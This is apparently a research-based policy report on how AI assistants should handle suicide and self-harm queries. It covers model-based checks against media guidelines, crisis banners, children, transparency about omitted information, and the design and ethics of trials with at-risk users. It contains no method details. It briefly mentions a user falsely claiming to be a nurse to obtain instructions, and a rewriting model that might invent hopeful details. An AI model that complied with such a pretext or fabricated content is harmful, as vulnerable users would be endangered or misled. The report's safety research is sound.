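In *The role of generative artificial intelligence in evaluating adherence*, Elyospeh, Nobile and colleagues (2025) extended the test to 120 articles in English, Hebrew and French. Agreement with the human raters was 0.79 for GPT-4o and 0.81 for the average of GPT-4o and Claude. The average human and model scores were almost identical, at 7.00 and 7.12, but the scores for individual articles differed more. The standard deviation of the differences was 1.19, so the two scores would differ by more than roughly 2.3 points for about one article in 20.

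Models and human raters can also give an article similar total scores while disagreeing about what is wrong with it. In one Hebrew example, both models found a mention of suicide in the headline, but neither human rater did. An assistant's designer needs to know whether a particular answer names the method, which a good total score does not establish.

Models agree with people less on harder judgements. In *Safer or Luckier?* (2025), every model tested as a safety judge agreed with human raters less than 60 per cent of the time on self-harm items. Newer models may do better, but *Agreement Between Large Language Models, Human Reviewers, and Authors* (2026) still found less agreement on complex items. It tested ChatGPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on 17 rheumatology articles, using a reporting checklist for medical research. The models agreed completely with the human reviewers on standard formatting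 items.

The checking model should therefore answer narrow questions, such as whether the draft names a method or a place, gives a single cause for a suicide, or includes a crisis contact. It should reject any draft that names a method, however well it scores otherwise. Human reviewers should also check for subtler faults, such as glorifying the person who died. Elyoseph and colleagues suggest having an expert review whatever the model flags, but a search answer has to appear within seconds, so staff could review a sample afterwards instead. After a celebrity's death, when thousands of people ask nearly the same thing, staff could approve one answer and reuse it.

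A preliminary study in the conference abstracts *Internet and Suicide Prevention* also scored GPT-4's responses against media guidelines. All the responses included a message of hope, and 72 per cent described alternatives to suicide. Some newspaper criteria need adapting for AI summaries. For example, instead of checking whether a story is on the front page, a reviewer would check whether the detail appears before the user clicks "show more".

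A model can also repair a draft. In *A Scalable AI-Based System for Evaluating and Enhancing Responsible Media Coverage*, Levi-Belz and Elyoseph (2026) had a model rewrite 120 articles. Adherence to the guidelines rose from about 45 to 85 per cent, and a new set of human raters confirmed the improvement. The abstract reports no test of whether the rewritten articles were still accurate. An assistant should check a repaired answer against its sources again, because a model told to add hope might invent hopeful details. The three newspaper studies share researchers, so other teams should try to repeat the results.

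Other checks, such as fetching cited pages again and comparing telephone numbers with a maintained list, do not need a model's judgement. Anthropic gets its helpline numbers from a directory provided by ThroughLine, a company that verifies helplines in more than 170 countries.

If a draft fails twice, the user should get crisis contacts, a prevention page and a coping story that staff have chosen in advance with clinicians.

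### Earlier messages, children and other languages

A question that seems harmless alone can be worrying given what the user said earlier. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes about earlier signs of risk that ChatGPT can use in later conversations. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns. It reports that safe responses improved by 50 per cent in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by 39 per cent across separate conversations. It does not give the starting rates, so readers can't tell how many unsafe responses remain.

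In OpenAI's evaluations, the summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but only 4.34 for factual accuracy. A false note that someone is suicidal could affect later answers to that person. An assistant should tell users that it keeps such notes and let them correct mistakes (J). Earlier messages can make the assistant more careful with method information but should never make it less careful. If a user expresses despair, the assistant can still show a notice ten messages later, but it should not give instructions because a user claimed to be a nurse.

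Long conversations are still harder for assistants than single questions. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6 per cent of single messages that showed clear risk, but in only 86 per cent of longer test conversations. The two tests covered different situations, so length may not explain the whole gap.

The policy changes little for children, because it already withholds method information from everyone. A child should get a young people's helpline, no retrieved pictures and no links to adult forums, even moderated ones. OpenAI's principles for users under 18 put safety ahead of other goals, encourage offline relationships and call for extra care when a teenager asks for help keeping unsafe behaviour secret. The assistant should encourage the child to tell a trusted adult but not insist on a parent, who may be part of the problem (J). Age checks are unreliable,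 and Saltz and Leibowicz note that nobody has settled whether a 13-year-old and a 17-year-old need the same protections. When age is uncertain, the children's version is the safer default for self-harm queries, because an adult loses little by receiving it.

The designer should test the whole process in each language. Google showed helpline notices less often in Spanish than in English, and a language model may have similar gaps. Partnership on AI's *How AI Companies are Handling Suicide and Self-Harm Today* lists detection across cultures as an unsolved problem. In the three-language study, models and raters agreed least in English, possibly because the English raters were not native speakers. Native speakers should therefore judge the tests. The checking model should also read the answer in the language the user will see, since a translation can reintroduce a stigmatising phrase that the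 draft avoided (J).

### What to tell users about omissions

An assistant that leaves something out should say so. OpenAI's Model Spec says a model should not quietly apply instructions in a way that would mislead the user, unless those instructions are confidential. In one example, a developer has told the model to use only metric units, and a user asks for a distance in miles. The model should say that it can't answer in miles, then give the distance in kilometres.

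For the query about the singer, one sentence is enough to explain the omission: "I've left out how she died, because detailed reports can put other people at risk." This gives the reason without suggesting that the reader is unwell. The assistant should not list the pages it dropped, since the list would help people find them. OpenAI similarly allows detailed safety policies to stay confidential if they contain hazardous information.

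A filter that removes pages before the model receives them can mislead the user. The model's answer may accurately state that its sources do not contain the information, and the user will conclude that the search found nothing. The filter should therefore notify the model that it removed something and why, without passing on the content (J).

Users also deserve an explanation of the banner. Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* tells them that a separate detection system triggers it, that they can dismiss it and that using the resources does not affect their account. It also says that Anthropic does not send their conversations to helplines, which may reassure people who avoid seeking help for fear that a call will bring the police. The banner does not reappear for about two hours after it is shown. This prevents nagging, but a person's danger can increase in that time, so a more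 serious message should bring it back sooner (J).

Some charities also say how they want AI systems to summarise their pages. The Molly Rose Foundation, for example, asks them to avoid graphic detail and follow responsible reporting guidelines, such as those from Samaritans. An assistant that already checks its answers against guidelines can do this easily.

### The case against the policy

The policy is paternalistic because it withholds lawful information from adults, most of whom are in no danger. A user with a serious interest in the subject may reasonably resent this. But the policy applies the same limits to everyone, so no one has to prove they are well, and it does not stop anyone from reading other sources. Because users can find the information elsewhere, the benefit is little more than a delay, which is enough to justify withholding instructions but not refusing to discuss suicide.

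A harder case is a terminally ill person who asks about assisted dying where it is legal. A classifier could easily treat this as a request for a method. The assistant should explain the law, who is eligible, how to apply and what palliative care can offer, and leave the medical procedure to the doctors involved (J). Refusing to answer would leave the patient without information about a legal choice. The person may also be suicidal in the ordinary sense, so the assistant should still ask how they are coping.

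Researchers would also lose some access. They could still get population figures, but someone studying the forum's posts or the toxicology of a poison would need more. A company could offer a separate service through universities and hospitals, which already check who their staff are and could keep a record of use. The policy would still put independent researchers at a disadvantage.

The objection about distrust is the hardest to answer. Some people tell an assistant what they would not tell a person. Members of Samaritans' panel of people with lived experience said chatbots can feel less judgemental and may be "better than nothing" outside office hours. Partnership on AI notes that some users do not want to be referred to a human. If people learn that the assistant withholds information, keeps notes and shows banners, they may hide their distress or switch to a product with fewer safeguards.

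Continuing the conversation after declining part of a request should reduce that risk, and so should being open about what is missing. Saying "I've left something out" might make some people look for it. Saying nothing would avoid that, but users would probably notice eventually, because the missing detail is often in the newspaper article the assistant cites. They would then have reason to doubt its other answers, including those about getting help.

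## Trials with people at risk, and how to judge a retrieval policy

Nobody has tested a policy like this one with real users, and a proper test would mean experimenting on people who may be suicidal. Koko, an online peer-support service, has run several experiments with such people. Its users post short, anonymous descriptions of what is troubling them, and other users suggest a less bleak way of looking at it.

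*Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment* (Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock, 2019) describes a 2017 trial of a short exercise for people reluctant to use crisis services. Koko's software randomly assigned each new user to one of two versions of the app. Of the 39,450 people who joined over about six weeks, 1,580 wrote a post that suggested a crisis. A classifier made that judgment, or three moderators did when the classifier's result was uncertain.

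All 1,580 participants saw a list of crisis services. The 805 people in the control group then carried on using Koko as usual. The app asked the other 775 how likely they were to try the services, and about a fifth answered "very likely". It showed the rest a menu of common worries, each with a brief reply. Just over half of this group said they only wanted to chat, 43 per cent did not want anyone to call the police, and 31 per cent said their thoughts were too intense. Those who feared a police visit could read that this happens in fewer than one case in a hundred.

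Five hours later, the app asked both groups whether they had tried any of the services. Among the 652 people who replied, 48.9 per cent of the exercise group and 39.8 per cent of the control group said they had. That is one extra person using a crisis service for every 11 offered the exercise. But 59 per cent of participants did not reply. If none of them used a service, the figures fall to 20.5 and 16.1 per cent, or one extra person for every 23 offered the exercise.

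The trial also does not show which part of the exercise worked. The app did not ask the control group how likely they were to use the services, so the question alone may have prompted some people to try them. The number of worries people read about made no difference. The outcome relied on people's own reports, and 41 per cent of those who had said they were not in crisis later reported using a crisis service. Jaroszewski and colleagues suspect that some of them had hidden a real crisis, but others may have ticked "yes" without contacting anyone.

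*Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline* describes a similar, later trial run by the Dutch national helpline. It recruited 1,222 people with severe suicidal thoughts and little wish to contact the helpline. Both groups answered a question about what was putting them off. One group then read a message tailored to their answer, with quotations from counsellors and a person who had sought help, and the other read standard advice. Of those who finished, 33.1 per cent of the tailored group clicked through to the helpline, compared with 35.7 per cent of the others, a difference that chance could easily explain. The tailored group rated themselves slightly more likely to make contact later, but more of them had dropped out before the end (40 per cent against 34 per cent).

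About a third of each group clicked, whereas fewer than a tenth of people who take the site's usual test go on to the contact page. The comparison is rough because the trial's participants were volunteers who completed every step. Still, an assistant could easily ask people what is keeping them from contacting the helpline and then give them a button for it, and these two steps may matter more than the wording of the message in between.

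### Koko's study of young people on social media

In August and September 2022, Koko tested a different exercise on people aged 18 to 25. Motherboard, Vice's technology site, reported in an article reproduced on downes.ca that software searched posts on platforms such as Tumblr and Discord for any of more than a thousand words and directed the people who had used them to Koko's chatbot. If their answers suggested they were at risk, the software randomly assigned them to one of two groups. The control group received a crisis line's number. The other group spent about a minute on a questionnaire that produced a safety plan, and also received a crisis line's details.

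*Improving Uptake of Mental Health Crisis Resources* (Cohen, Dobias and colleagues, 2023) describes a study of 374 people. Those who made a plan reported a larger fall in hopelessness ten minutes later and were more than twice as likely to say they had used the resources they received.

Participants had agreed only to Koko's privacy policy and terms of service, which allowed the use of their data for research. Stony Brook University, where some of the researchers worked, classed the project as "nonhuman subjects research". Jessica Schleider, a co-author, told Motherboard that this was because her laboratory only analysed anonymous data from an evaluation Koko planned and ran. The university had classed an earlier Koko study the same way, according to *Single-Session Interventions Embedded Within Tumblr*.

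Arthur Caplan, a bioethicist at New York University, called the study "completely, horribly unethical" because it tried an unproven intervention on people who might be suicidal. Eric Perakslis of the Duke Clinical Research Institute said that the demographic data could identify participants, and that nothing in the study protected people from exchanges that made them feel worse. John Draper, a former director of the 988 line, was reassured that people had felt more hopeful, but he wanted researchers to keep following up with anyone who agreed.

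Rob Morris, Koko's co-founder and an author of both studies, replied that a separate consent form would have driven many people away before they reached help. He would not say whether the participants had meaningfully consented. He said that Koko had looked at effects beyond ten minutes, and that social media platforms usually don't follow up.

Some of the criticism was misplaced. The exercise was a fixed questionnaire, though Malwarebytes' *"Just awful" experiment points suicidal teens at chatbot* (2023) describes it as powered by AI. Readers may have confused it with a separate Koko experiment, in which AI helped users write messages to one another. AI Now Institute's *Mental health service criticised for experiment with AI chatbot* covers that dispute, which was partly about whether recipients knew of the AI's role. Everyone in the 2022 study received a crisis line's number, so nobody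 got less than a platform would normally offer.

The criticism about consent is much stronger. The Dutch helpline asked people with severe suicidal thoughts for informed consent and still recruited 1,222 of them in about two months. Those who declined went straight to the usual self-test, so asking for consent did not keep anyone from getting help. These people had chosen to visit a helpline's website and may have been more patient than people identified by software on Tumblr, but Koko could have offered the same alternative to those who declined. The university's ruling also depended on who did the recruiting, so its review did not cover the risks to participants.

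### Why deaths can rarely be the outcome

Neither Koko nor the Dutch helpline tried to measure suicides. Suppose researchers want to know whether a new retrieval policy reduces suicides by 10 per cent in a population where 14 in every 100,000 people die by suicide each year. They want an 80 per cent chance of detecting the fall if it is real (the trial's power) and accept a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm if it is not. The number of people needed in each group, n, depends on the risk of death without the policy, p₁, and with it, p₂:

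n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent level and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent power. Here p₁ is 0.00014 and p₂ is 0.000126:

n ≈ 7.84 × 0.000266 ÷ (0.000014)² ≈ 10.6 million

The trial would have to follow about 21 million people for a year, with roughly 1,490 deaths expected in one group and 1,340 in the other. By comparison, detecting a difference as large as the one in Koko's first trial takes about 460 replies from each group.

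Recruiting people at higher risk helps a great deal, as the next table shows.

| Suicides per 100,000 people a year | People per group to detect a 10% fall | People per group to detect a 50% fall |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 10.6 million | 336,000 |
| 140 | 1.06 million | 34,000 |
| 1,000 | 148,000 | 4,700 |

A 50 per cent fall is far more than anyone should expect from changing which web pages an assistant summarises. Even 10 per cent is optimistic for a whole population, because many people who die by suicide never ask an assistant about suicide. If one in ten did, and the policy prevented a tenth of those deaths, the population's suicides would fall by only 1 per cent. A trial would need about 1.1 billion people in each group to detect that, so it should enrol only people who make self-harm queries.

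The largest companies have enough users at risk for a trial. OpenAI has said that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in any given week. Michigan Public's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) puts this at more than 1.35 million people a week. But OpenAI cannot tell from its logs which of them later died. To find out, researchers would have to match accounts to death records, which requires names and dates of birth that many users have never given and would not want attached to these conversations.

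Non-fatal attempts are more common than deaths. If one suicidal act in twelve is fatal, as in the American figures, a trial that counted all suicidal acts would need about 900,000 people per group. Researchers would still need hospital records, which would miss people who never went to hospital.

### What researchers can count instead

Most trials will have to use a substitute for deaths, and each of the usual ones can mislead.

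**Later searches** are easy to count but hard to interpret, as in the Bing log study. Bojanić, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Modest google trends associations with mental health patient and general population deaths*, asked British mental health patients what they had typed when looking for suicide-related material, and 196 answered. The researchers then compared national search volumes for these terms with monthly suicides from 2011 to 2022. Only 18 of 448 correlations were statistically significant, and none was strong. In some cases, searches for methods or for large prevention charities rose two or three months before suicides fell.

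The patients' answers are more helpful than national totals, which cannot show what one person's search means. Among the patients, 55 per cent had looked for help and 69 per cent for methods, so at least 24 per cent had done both. A trial that counted every later search about suicide as a failure would count a person looking for a charity as harmed by the assistant.

**Helpline contact** is closer to a real benefit, but more contact is not always better. An assistant that helped someone make a safety plan and ring a friend might reduce calls, while one that repeated a number in every reply might increase them without helping anyone. Helplines are often anonymous, so researchers rely on counting clicks or asking people what they did. These measures can give conflicting results, as they did in the Dutch trial, and very different rates. Nearly half of the patients in Bojanić and colleagues'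 sample who had seen prevention messages online said they had called a helpline or visited a prevention site, whereas about 1.5 per cent of people in the Bing study clicked the notice.

**Self-reported suicidal thoughts** are the closest of the three to what a trial is meant to change, but the people in most danger may be the least likely to answer. In Koko's first trial, 51 per cent of those who did not reply to the follow-up were at high risk, compared with 46 per cent of those who did. If one version of an assistant drives away its unhappiest users, those who remain will look healthier than the full group would have. *Who and what retrospective risk assessments miss* describes another problem, that some adolescents report suicidal thoughts on their phones at the time and later deny having had them.

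Researchers should choose the main outcome before the trial begins. With several imperfect measures available, one of them will often look good by chance.

### Does asking about suicide cause harm?

Researchers have to ask about suicidal thoughts to measure them, and many ethics reviewers fear that asking makes people worse. *Research on the pathophysiology, treatment, and prevention of suicide* cites a 2015 survey in which 65 per cent of ethics committee members worried that suicide research might increase participants' risk.

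The best evidence against this fear comes from a randomised study in schools by Gould and colleagues, which *Identifying Ethical Issues in Mental Health Research with Minors Adolescents* summarises. Students who answered questions about suicide were no more likely to report suicidal thoughts afterwards than students who were not asked. Among students already at high risk, those who were asked were less distressed.

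*On the Iatrogenic Risk of Assessing Suicidality* (2018) pooled 13 studies and also found no significant harm. In *The benefits and risks of asking research participants about suicide* (2018), Blades, Stritzke and colleagues found a small fall in suicidal thoughts across 18 studies (an eighth of a standard deviation) and lower odds of suicidal behaviour. The fall is weak evidence that asking helps, because it compares people before and after, and people who join a study at a bad time tend to improve anyway. The absence of a rise is more informative, and Blades and colleagues advise ethics boards to weigh it against what would be lost by blocking research.

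In many newer studies, people answer questions on their phones several times a day. *Examination of Acceptability, Feasibility, and Iatrogenic Effects of Ecological Momentary Assessment (EMA)* compared surveys with and without questions about suicide over two weeks and found no difference in suicidal thoughts, attempts or self-harm. In *Effects of frequent assessments on the severity of suicidal thoughts*, suicidal thoughts eased on average among 83 young outpatients in China, though individuals varied.

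These averages can hide a few people who react badly. Spangenberg, Spahn and colleagues (2026), in *Qualitative content analysis of reactivity effects and feasibility of ecological momentary assessments*, interviewed 16 people from a long study of this kind. Some said the prompts had occasionally triggered or intensified suicidal thoughts, although the researchers found no sign that the prompts had led to suicidal acts. A September 2026 protocol, *Monitoring Within-Person Dynamics in Adolescents Hospitalized for Acute Suicidal Distress*, overstates the evidence when it says that no empirical data indicate any harm. *Adolescents' reactions to participating in ethically sensitive research* found that young people upset by a survey were more likely to injure themselves, but they may have been more distressed to begin with.

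So researchers can ask participants directly about suicide, as long as they can skip questions or stop. This evidence does not show that it is safe to give people whatever an assistant might retrieve. *Longitudinal studies support the safety and ethics of virtual reality suicide* acknowledges that most laboratory procedures have had low to moderate intensity. Answering a questionnaire is very different from reading about suicide methods or spending hours with a chatbot that agrees that one's situation is hopeless.

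### Designs for testing a retrieval policy

The table lists the designs roughly in order, from those with the least risk to users to those with the most realistic conditions. The safeguards are suggestions, though existing studies already use several.

| Design | Consent and privacy | When to stop | Duty to respond | Welfare of raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted queries rated by clinicians | No real users, so no consent or private logs | Pause if raters show strain | Warn the company about dangerous answers before publishing | Limited hours, support, freedom to withdraw |
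| Surveys of consenting users | Full consent; names stored apart from answers | Pause if participants become more distressed | Crisis contacts throughout; a clinician for imminent danger | Support for staff who read written answers |
| Randomising between two acceptable responses | Brief consent, with the normal service for those who decline; logs without names | Independent monitors compare the groups at fixed dates | Full crisis help in both groups | Raters read a sample, with names removed |
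| Staged rollout | Public notice and an opt-out from use of logs; regional totals | Delay the next stage if warning signs appear | The product's normal crisis help at every stage | Little reading needed |
| Interrupted time series | Public notice; weekly totals only | Reverse the change if harm seems likely | The product's normal crisis help | None needed for totals |

**Scripted queries** should come first because a dangerous answer reaches only a tester. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) reports 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots, run in September 2026. A simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts, refused each suggestion of outside help up to ten times, and then changed the subject.

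Every chatbot recommended help, nearly always in its first reply. Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped recommending outside help after one refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash usually continued through all ten refusals. The Claude models still asked about the user's safety in nearly every reply, but Gemini 3.7 Flash rarely asked once the user had changed the subject. In all five cases where the researchers could compare two versions of a chatbot, the newer one stopped recommending help sooner. Of 8,818 replies that urged the user to seek help, only 2 per cent asked what was putting the user off, the question at the centre of the Koko and Dutch trials.

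Nepal and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how persistent a chatbot should be. A scripted test can show that one system repeats a helpline number ten times and another once, but not which a real person would find more helpful. They also tested the systems through the companies' APIs without system prompts, so the consumer apps may behave differently.

The study produced 41,450 replies. At two minutes each, a person would need about 1,380 hours to read them, including some 450 hours on replies from before the user changed the subject. Nepal and colleagues had a language model code the replies instead. One researcher checked 100 of them and agreed with the model on 91 per cent of judgements. This spares people distressing reading, but one person's view of 100 replies is a weak check. Several clinicians could each rate a larger sample over a few weeks, with someone to talk to and no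 penalty for dropping out.

Simulated conversations also contain nobody's private data, so other teams can inspect them. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) makes its conversations, code and clinicians' ratings public. Testers of a search-enabled assistant should also save the pages it retrieved, because the web changes daily and that alone might change the results of a later test. Before releasing the files, they should remove any information about suicide or self-harm methods.

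Testers also need many queries. If 300 independent queries produce no method information, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1 per cent. To rule out a rate above one in 10,000, they would need about 30,000 independent queries without a failure. Repeating one query thousands of times is no substitute, because the main uncertainty is about wordings that nobody has tried.

**Surveys of consenting users** can show whether an answer felt dismissive or whether someone followed a link. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026) warned participants that the survey covered suicidal thoughts, gave them a helpline number and let them leave at any time. The study described in *Understanding suicidal transitions in Australian adults* goes further by having a psychologist assess anyone who reports a recent attempt or asks for a call. Researchers who promise this must have someone available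 to make the calls.

Participants can also donate their own search histories, which is better than relying on memory. *Study Design and Lessons Learned From Using Google Takeout Donations* reports that this is hard to do well. Payment attracted fraudulent participants, and technology companies could not or would not hand over data in bulk. People who agree to share their records may also differ from those who refuse, and people may search differently when they know researchers are watching. Surveys also cannot include anyone who has died.

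Randomly assigning people to one of two acceptable responses gives the clearest evidence of cause and effect. Both responses should withhold method information and give crisis contacts. One of them might also include a first-person coping story, or ask what is stopping the person from calling. Researchers should not assign anyone to a response they already believe is worse.

In *Cloze*, Flathers, Cipriani and Torous (2026) present a platform they have built that could run such trials. It lets researchers assign participants to different models or instructions, records consent, and can keep all the data inside a hospital or university. Researchers cannot remove its rules on crises and forbidden content for an individual study. But these rules are partly instructions to a model, which may not follow them, and Flathers and colleagues do not guarantee that it will. Their current study teaches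 thinking skills and is not about suicide. To test retrieval policies, researchers would need to add a way to retrieve web pages and keep them the same for both groups.

**Staged rollout**, which statisticians call a stepped-wedge trial, introduces a change in one region after another, in random order, until everyone has it. It suits a company that already has to translate its policy and check helpline numbers for each region. The main difficulty is that other changes during the rollout, such as a celebrity's suicide or a new model release, could hide the policy's effect. The company should therefore keep the model the same or record every update.

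*A regional systems intervention for suicide prevention in the Netherlands (SUPREMOCOL)* describes a staged trial with a useful rule for suicides among people in its monitoring system. The researchers report each one to the ethics committee, the sponsor and the funder, and a detailed assessment of any link with the trial then informs advice on whether to continue. A single suicide should not automatically end a large trial, because 14 a year are expected among 100,000 people at ordinary risk. But monitors should not wait for a clear difference in deaths, which might never emerge. They should also stop the trial if one version starts disclosing method information or sending people to a telephone number that no longer works.

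**An interrupted time series** is the fallback when a company changes its product everywhere at once. Researchers compare weekly calls to helplines, or later the number of suicides, with the numbers expected from earlier trends. The company can help by announcing the date in advance and giving helplines time to prepare for more calls. This design requires no access to anyone's conversations, but its results are the most easily distorted by an unrelated event.

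### Withholding a notice from a control group

The Koko, Dutch helpline and Australian Google Ads trials all gave everyone a way to reach crisis services, so none of them can show whether a helpline notice is better than no notice. Finding out would mean withholding the notice from some people who may be suicidal.

There is a respectable case for running trials with people at risk. Nobody has shown that notices prevent suicides, and some people in the British interviews felt more hopeless after a referral. If experts are unsure whether something helps, a control group loses nothing known to be valuable. Companies also change their products for everyone without asking permission or measuring the result. It would be odd to forbid a careful comparison of two versions while allowing a company to release a new model to millions of people that stops giving referrals sooner.

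The benefit of a notice is unproven, but there are better reasons to expect it to help than to harm. Someone who has just written that they intend to die should always see it. British and Australian rules would forbid hiding it for many searches anyway.

A better trial would add notices where people do not see them now, such as after vague statements of hopelessness or in languages in which the notice rarely appears. A company could introduce them in random order, so that the control group sees what it would have seen anyway and gets the notice later. Arguably, a company that expects the notice to help should show it to everyone immediately. That is a good reason to keep the delay short, though checking telephone numbers and training extra helpline staff will take some time anyway. For explicit statements of intent, researchers can compare two kinds of notice, such as a telephone number alone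 and the same number with a chat button and a sentence about what happens on a call.

### Who should hold the data and review the study

A company that runs its own trial has a stake in the result, and its staff could see who had written about suicide. *Promises and Pitfalls of Internet Search Data in Mental Health* (Loch and Kotov, 2025) recommends that universities lead research on search data, with technology companies supporting them. Saltz and Leibowicz similarly call for a neutral body to hold data. Loch and Kotov found only nine studies that linked individuals' searches to their mental health, typically with 100 participants or fewer, so current arrangements also produce little evidence.

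The company could remove names and account details and send the university only the conversations in the trial. If researchers needed to match people to death records, a health agency could do the matching and return totals for each group. Removing names alone is not enough. Motherboard cites a finding that 15 demographic facts could identify almost any American. Koko's researchers had only a few such facts, but a conversation about someone's family, job and town can easily contain more. Researchers should therefore keep full conversations as briefly as possible and publish paraphrases instead of quotations.

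An outside ethics committee that includes people who have been suicidal should review the whole trial, including recruitment by the company. The Quebec prevention service suicide.ca already promises users that an institutional ethics committee will review any sharing of their anonymous data. The agreement should also stop the company from blocking publication of a result it dislikes.

Some proposals from 2026 go further. *Generative AI Chatbots Could Take Over Our Emotional Lives* calls for independent trials large enough to detect effects, and suggests that technology companies pay into an independent research fund. It also proposes a public register where users, relatives and health professionals can report harm, as they can for medicines. *Large language models in adolescent suicide prevention* calls for trials in real services instead of more isolated benchmarks, and for data linked to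 clinical outcomes.

The register would be the quickest of these to set up. It could not show how common harm is, because nobody would know how many people used the assistant without reporting anything, and press coverage of one case would bring in more reports. But a dozen similar reports about the same kind of answer would give a company good reason to check that kind of answer the same day, long before any trial could finish.
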